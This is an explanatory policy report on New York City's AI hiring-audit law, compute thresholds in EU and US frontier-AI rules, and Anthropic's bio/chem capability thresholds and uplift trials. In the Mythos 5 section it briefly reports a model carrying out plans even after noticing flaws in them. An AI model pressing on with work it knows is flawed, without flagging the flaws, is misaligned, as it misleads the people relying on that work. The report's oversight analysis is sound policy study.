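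The rules for measuring both sets of numbers are loose. An auditor may pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance for not separating pooled ratios from ratios for a single position. An invented example shows how pooling can make a gap disappear.

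| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results did not measure the tool's behavior. Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the baseline is the group with the highest selection rate.

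The most common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race or sex, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

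Suppose 40 of 100 women advanced, the rate for men was 50%, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.8. But if all the unknown applicants were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of them advanced, and the ratio could be as low as 0.4. Under the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

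In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These 17 have not been proved, and one company may account for several. Researchers already knew that all 32 companies had posted an audit, so neither review could detect employers that should have posted one and did not.

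The city relies mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP replied to the review that there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That is weak reassurance, because the agency was barely looking for such evidence and applicants rarely know enough to complain.

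Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely uses it. DCWP blames limited resources for the lack of proactive enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, the city could enforce the law much better without amending it.

### Whether disclosure is enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving out a passing value, since a strict floor of 0.8 would ban some fair tools by chance and allow some unfair ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how disclosure was supposed to work instead. An applicant would see that a company uses AI, read the audit, and decide whether the tool was likely to be biased against her. Enough such decisions would push employers toward less biased software.

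Applicants can't use the audits if they can't find them. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit and often ran out of time. None of the reports explained the results well enough to guide a decision. Even a clear report would lack the most useful baseline, because employers publish nothing about the bias of the human recruiters who would otherwise screen the applications. Local Law 144 also doesn't require employers to offer another way to apply, so an applicant who distrusts the tool may have to give up on the job.

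Disclosure has been more useful to researchers. Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the low ratios if employers had not published them. It also affected one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs. That may not have reduced discrimination, since the recruiters who replaced the software could be more biased. Disclosure also has to lead somebody to act. The city cannot punish a low ratio, and the EEOC is withdrawing from adverse-impact cases, so most of the pressure on employers now has to come from private lawsuits and bad publicity.

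Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. On its own, this could make matters worse by giving employers a stronger reason to pool their data favorably or declare their tool not covered. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A minimum would work only if the city first settled which tools the law covers and how auditors must measure them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and collecting all audits in one public repository.

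### Changes in 2026

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's official page on the law, still lists the original duties to audit, publish and notify. Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to track complaints, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, to study why so few people complain, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

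In November, the law firm WilmerHale told companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm was describing the whole agency, which enforces many laws besides the one on bias audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

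Since January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York City, by contrast, penalizes employers only for paperwork violations.

Federal changes may also leave New York's auditors with less data. The EEOC separately plans to drop the requirement that employers keep data for analyzing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and it has proposed ending the workforce report from which DCWP took its categories. According to National Law Review, the two steps could remove the main federal mandate to collect applicants' demographic data, which auditors need to calculate impact ratios.

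## Training compute as the trigger for AI regulation in Europe and the United States

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties on the model's developer. The threshold is 10^26 in California's law on frontier models and in a New York state law that takes effect in January 2027.

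New York City's hiring law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and outsiders cannot check their decisions. A training compute threshold makes it easier to determine whether a law applies, but compute is a poor predictor of harm.

### How to estimate training compute

During training, a language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The standard estimate is therefore

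training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

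6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This estimate is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the estimate with a more detailed calculation and find a difference of only about 6%.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months.

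The simple formula can give a badly wrong estimate for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active ones, and the Commission offers the formula only for models that use all their parameters.

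Regulators also have to decide which operations count. The European Commission includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data (training data written by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model that is then used to train a smaller one (distillation). A small model can therefore gain abilities from a very large one and stay below the threshold, at least when another company trained the large one.

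Developers' estimates of training compute only have to be accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold. This hardly matters for the largest models, but it can be unclear whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

### What crossing 10^25 means in the European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies budget for compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run, so notification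 may come months before the model exists.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit test results showing that its model is far weaker than the leading ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as evidence that there is none. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

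The Commission interprets "most advanced" relative to the current field, not as a fixed level of ability. A model that would have led the field in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026, and its developer can use this to rebut the presumption. This makes an outdated threshold less harmful, although each developer has to make the argument separately.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include test results, the size of the training data, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or its ability to use other software can be decisive. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

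Crossing the threshold does not itself ban a model, but the developer must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer for violations, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not its duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

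The European Commission so far seems to prefer persuasion. It describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

### Companies define acceptable risk

The 10^25 threshold determines which developers must manage systemic risk, but not how much risk they may accept. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, the companies make the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but signing and following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, among others. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

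Under that chapter, a company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It normally defines the tiers by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is appropriate. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must strengthen the safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or not release it.

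This supplies a rationale and a consequence, two requirements that a compute figure alone cannot meet. But the Code sets no maximum probability of harm. Two companies could give different answers about the same capability, each with a reasonable justification, and the Commission would have to decide whether either was wrong. The experts in the 2024 survey strongly opposed letting companies alone set thresholds. Under the Code, companies write the first draft of the standard the Commission will use to judge them, but the Commission reviews their frameworks, so they do not set thresholds entirely alone.

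### The American figure of 10^26

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they were using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined better criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government's newer threshold for reviewing models is based on capabilities and is classified.

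California's legislature used the same number in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and later added a second condition, that training had cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of his objections was that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which again defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

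SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

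The requirement to follow the framework makes a company's own promises legally binding, and critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. A company can change its framework without the state's permission, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered by the requirement.

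New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated extensive changes that removed this ban and made the law similar to California's SB 53.

| Rule | Training compute | Other condition | Main consequence |
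|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None, but the developer can rebut the presumption | Assess and reduce systemic risks; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Report training plans and test results to the government |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; penalties up to $1 million per violation |
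| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These rules use training compute to determine which companies must answer further questions, and none of them bans a model for using too much. The European and state laws let the companies decide much of what their answers contain.

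### Where the numbers came from

The Act's preamble justifies the use of compute by treating it as a relevant approximation of a model's capabilities, but the European legislators did not explain why they chose 10^25. Erben and colleagues say the figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. That would fit GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

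The American order gave no reason for 10^26 either. Most plausibly, the White House wanted to cover the next generation of models and leave existing ones alone. When the order came out, no publicly known training run had reached 10^26 operations. By July 2024, xAI had assembled 100,000 chips of the kind that Meta used, enough to perform that many operations in 29 days at 40% of peak speed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act later kept the same number.

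The Commission did publish a calculation for a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. To justify this figure, it estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. It had first proposed a different value, but changed it after concluding that some of its original examples were academic models that the Act was not meant to cover. Critics can check the examples and argue for others, which they cannot do for the 10^25 threshold, although that threshold has much greater consequences.

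A threshold is also hard to update if its purpose is unexplained. If the European threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, it should rise over time. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so after two years the threshold should be 16 to 25 times higher, between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26. If it is meant to cover every model with certain dangerous abilities, it should fall. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so after two years the threshold should be an eighth of its original value, or 1.25 × 10^24. The resulting thresholds differ by a factor of at least 128.

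The Act supports both readings. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which implies a rising threshold. But the systemic risks it is supposed to prevent, such as harm to public health and security, don't disappear when a more capable model is released. Safeguards elsewhere in society might reduce these risks, as Erben and colleagues point out, but this has to be shown for each risk.

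### How well compute tracks capability

In 2023, perhaps only one model had exceeded 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that it believed had done so, from about a dozen developers. Erben and colleagues think regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would cross the threshold between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to be much help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire.

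Missing dangerous models is worse than catching too many, which costs money. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, came out in January 2025. Its developer built it on DeepSeek-V3 and reported results on mathematics and programming comparable to OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its compute went into training after the main run. That would put the total near 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would have to notice the model and justify the designation instead of relying on the presumption.

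More training compute does not always produce a better model, even within one company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, and OpenAI apparently got better results from putting more effort into later stages of training, especially on reasoning, than from making the initial run larger. A compute threshold set between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable GPT-5.

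Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would become useless if companies could keep improving existing models through additional training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this at the time. GPT-5 is a partial example of such improvement. It may have been an exception, because Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had more chips.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model performs in use. A reasoning model can run for much longer on harder problems, which often improves its answers. If a company lets the same model run ten times as long on each problem, the model's abilities may increase substantially with no change in its training compute. Connecting the model to other software, such as a web browser or a programming environment, can have a similar effect.

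Even if compute predicted capabilities perfectly, none of these measurements would show how much harm a model does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested, points out that compute doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. A model on a company's own servers and one that anybody can download may have taken the same number of operations to train, but only the company that hosts its model can block a user who asks for help with a weapon.

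### Compute as a first filter

The strongest reason to keep using compute as the trigger is that the alternatives can't be measured before training. A developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. If a law regulates how a company protects a model from theft during training, the company needs to know before training starts that the law applies.

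Compute is also expensive, so small developers, such as a university group or a startup that adapts an existing model for hospitals, will rarely come near 10^25 operations. They don't need lawyers or a testing program to find out that the strictest duties don't apply to them. A capability threshold would require at least some testing from every developer it might cover.

The third advantage is that outsiders can check the figure, although less easily than its defenders sometimes suggest. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both the formula-based and hardware-based estimates, because a large discrepancy between them would reveal a mistake or a lie. A regulator could also investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but regulators may need new legal powers to get this information.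 A developer using its own chips in another country would be harder to check.

Bommasani and colleagues regard this kind of check as essential and cite New York City's hiring law as a warning. They still conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. Like Koessler and colleagues, they think it works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. They recommend choosing a metric that matches the purpose of the law, which could be tests of dangerous capabilities for a law against misuse, or the number of users for a law about society's dependence on AI. Lawmakers should also be able to replace the metric, not just change its threshold.

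By this standard, the design of the European rule is better than its choice of threshold. The presumption works as a filter because a developer can rebut it and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. SB 53 allows neither, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however dangerous it is, and a developer above 10^26 cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless. This makes coverage more predictable, and the duties are light enough that covering a harmless model does little damage. The inability to cover a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious weakness.

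SB 53's revenue test also partly conflicts with the advice Newsom received. Bommasani and colleagues caution against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, because small organizations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering such large companies by also requiring 10^26 operations, but a well-funded laboratory with little revenue can still train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework.

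### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying rules to companies rather than to individual models. A company would be covered once it spends more than a certain amount per year on AI research and development, or on compute. They estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, so the list of regulated companies would be short and fairly stable. Banking and insurance supervisors already work in a similar way, because risky financial products change faster than rules about individual products can.

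They argue for company-wide rules partly because it is hard to define a model. Companies now combine several models with other software, and the danger may come from the combination. Some risks do not come from a released model. An employee might sabotage a company's internal safety systems, or a rival might steal a training method that would make dangerous models much cheaper to build. A rule that covers the whole company can address both. It would also be less sensitive to whether a developer uses its compute for initial training, later training, or running the finished model.

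A spending threshold has some of the same weaknesses as a compute threshold. Someone still has to choose and justify the amount, and companies can argue about which expenses count as AI research. It also depends on the most dangerous systems continuing to come from the biggest spenders. That is likely for new capabilities, because exploring them is expensive, but less likely a year or two later, when better methods let a smaller company reproduce them for much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only ones, and a regulator could combine them with a power to designate individual models, as the Commission can.

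SB 53 is already a compromise between the two approaches. It uses compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to select the large ones, and the duty it places on them covers their general safety procedures, including their internal use of frontier models. But revenue is a poorer measure than spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, because a new laboratory may spend billions of dollars on research before it sells anything.

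### Attempts to revise the thresholds

The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, but the Commission also decides when an amendment is necessary.

Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risks, also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews matter more than the new number because, at the growth rates they report, the increase would offset only about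 a year and a half of growth in training compute.

The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is backwards if the aim is a threshold with a clear rationale, because the Commission would be choosing a new number before deciding what it should identify. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, even though dozens more models were about to cross it. The Commission does not appear to have changed it by December.

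California's figure has not changed either. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department can only advise, so the legislature will have to vote again to change the figure.

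## Anthropic's thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons

Laws on frontier AI require large developers to write safety frameworks but let them decide most of the contents. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any of these laws took effect. The policy describes dangerous capabilities that an AI model might have and links each to safeguards.

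The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons have affected releases since May 2025. They are written in words rather than numbers, and nobody can test them directly, because no company can ask volunteers to build a weapon. Anthropic has to use exams, written plans and harmless laboratory work to judge whether a model has crossed them.

### Safeguards and the people who decide on them

The first version of the policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of capability with safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

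Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm. The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets users who need exemptions, pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model against theft.

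In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its plan to rely on tests specified in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required itself to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the threshold. A model can no longer pass just because a test is out of date, but outsiders can't tell beforehand which result would count as a failure.

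Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and appears to be the latest version, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may then develop or release. They must inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Neither has to approve the decision unless it rests largely on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, in which case both must.

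The trust can also demand an external review and approves the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, without judging whether its decisions were right. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but had not concluded that it had. It described the safeguards as a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and kept the option of removing them if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

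This puts the burden of proof on the company. Because Anthropic could not show that the model was below the threshold, the safeguards applied. OSHA's original policy on carcinogens used the same logic, but a regulator imposed that burden, whereas Anthropic imposed it on itself. OpenAI later reasoned similarly about the hacking ability of one of its models.

Caution was also easier because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared them in anticipation of such a model, although its previous model did not need them. Without that preparation, the same uncertainty would have delayed the release, and Anthropic would have had a much stronger incentive to find that the model was below the threshold.

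Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Anthropic described the trial in the system card for Opus 4. A system card is the report on a model's tests that Anthropic publishes when it releases the model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans.

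| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had said that an uplift of 5 times or more would indicate significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was below both values, but so close to 2.8 that Anthropic did not consider the risk ruled out. In TIME's report on the release, copied on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modeling suggested that a user might be able to make something like COVID.

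Anthropic was right not to rely on the uplift figure of 2.5 times, because it depends heavily on the baseline. The company gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for the internet-only group's average. If that group's true average was 22% and the score for Opus 4 stayed the same, the uplift was 2.9 times, which is above the lower value. With the same Opus 4 score, the uplift was more than 5 times if the true average was 12%, and only 1.7 times if it was 38%.

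The upper value, an uplift of 5 times, could not be reached from a baseline of 25%. Even if a model gave every participant a perfect plan, their score of 100% would be only 4 times the baseline. Stating the values as absolute scores, or as a difference in percentage points, would have avoided this problem.

The measured uplift also depends on the comparison tool. The uplift from Opus 4 was only 1.5 times when measured against Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day without ASL-3 safeguards. Comparing each model with the one before it can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

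### Novices in a real laboratory

A written plan is also a proxy, because someone can write a good plan and still fail in the laboratory, where much of the skill is manual. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

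The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. So few people succeeded that even if models had doubled the success rate to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

Other results favored the models slightly. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with models than without. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial,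 so it is weaker evidence.

Whichever side had the burden of proof could not meet it with this interval, which includes both no effect and a 2.62-fold improvement. Comparing the upper end with Anthropic's slightly higher value of 2.8 means little, because Anthropic's trial scored written plans and neither study shows how such scores translate into laboratory success.

The trial is still good evidence against a large effect in mid-2025. Models that outperformed experts on biology tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Companies should therefore be careful about inferring real-world danger from test scores.

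The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. The models it tested often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and participants had trouble getting accurate, specific help from them. Better models could remove both obstacles. Other obstacles may persist, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because it helps to watch someone do the work. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models and a new internet-only group, and no published study appears to have done this with 2026 models.

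A real attack would also be easier than the trial in some ways and harder in others. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks or recruit helpers, but would first have to find a laboratory. Because the participants were novices working alone, the trial doesn't measure how much a model would help a team of trained scientists.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has one threshold for novices and another for expert teams. The current policy defines them as follows.

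| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weapon | Known, with potential for catastrophic damage | New, with potential for harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
| Who gets help | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain the weapon and use it | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit |
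| Stated baseline | None | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Extend safeguards at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |

CB-1 now has little effect on decisions because Anthropic assumes by default that a model has passed it, unless the company has compelling evidence to the contrary. In its system card for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had passed CB-1 but treated it as having done so.

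Anthropic would struggle to use a strict cutoff instead, because a model could fall below it and look safe just by giving shorter answers. In one test, which consists of two long virology tasks, the company considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task but 0.77 on the other, slightly below an older model's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, and did not believe the model had become less capable.

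CB-2 was a harder decision. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" but judged that it had not crossed the threshold. The strongest evidence for a crossing came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert on language models. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three included a general microbiologist. All six pairs used Mythos 5 to design a defense against an imaginary crop disease in 16 hours. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

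This suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, which is the concern of CB-2. But with only six pairs, a random ranking would have put generalists in the top two places one time in five. Every pair also had the model, so the only baseline was the graders' guess about how long the work would have taken without it.

Other evidence suggested that the model's abilities were limited. In a separate trial, five three-person teams planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, and it expected the model to perform worse outside the tests, as Anthropic had seen in software engineering.

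Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. The model stayed below CB-2 because the threshold concerns replacing a specialist rather than helping one. This distinction is questionable from the standpoint of risk. If a model raises an expert team's chance of success from 2% to 4%, the risk from that team doubles, even though the team still needs its specialist.

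A threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons, and Mythos 5 might well have crossed it. On May 26, 2026, two weeks before the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new definition may be better, since scarce expertise could be the main thing that prevents attacks with such weapons. But the company was able to redefine the threshold when it presumably already had some idea of what its next model could do.

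The decision had limited practical effect because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with new classifiers that block advanced biology research, and gave only vetted users access to the model's advanced biology abilities, through Mythos 5. These measures are close to what Anthropic's plan for itself requires at CB-2. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and at CB-2 they would probably require enough security to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic admitted that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5 without its safeguards. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed CB-2, it would therefore have failed to meet the standard it recommends to others, but its policy would not have obliged it to stop.

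### Later models and the cost of the safeguards

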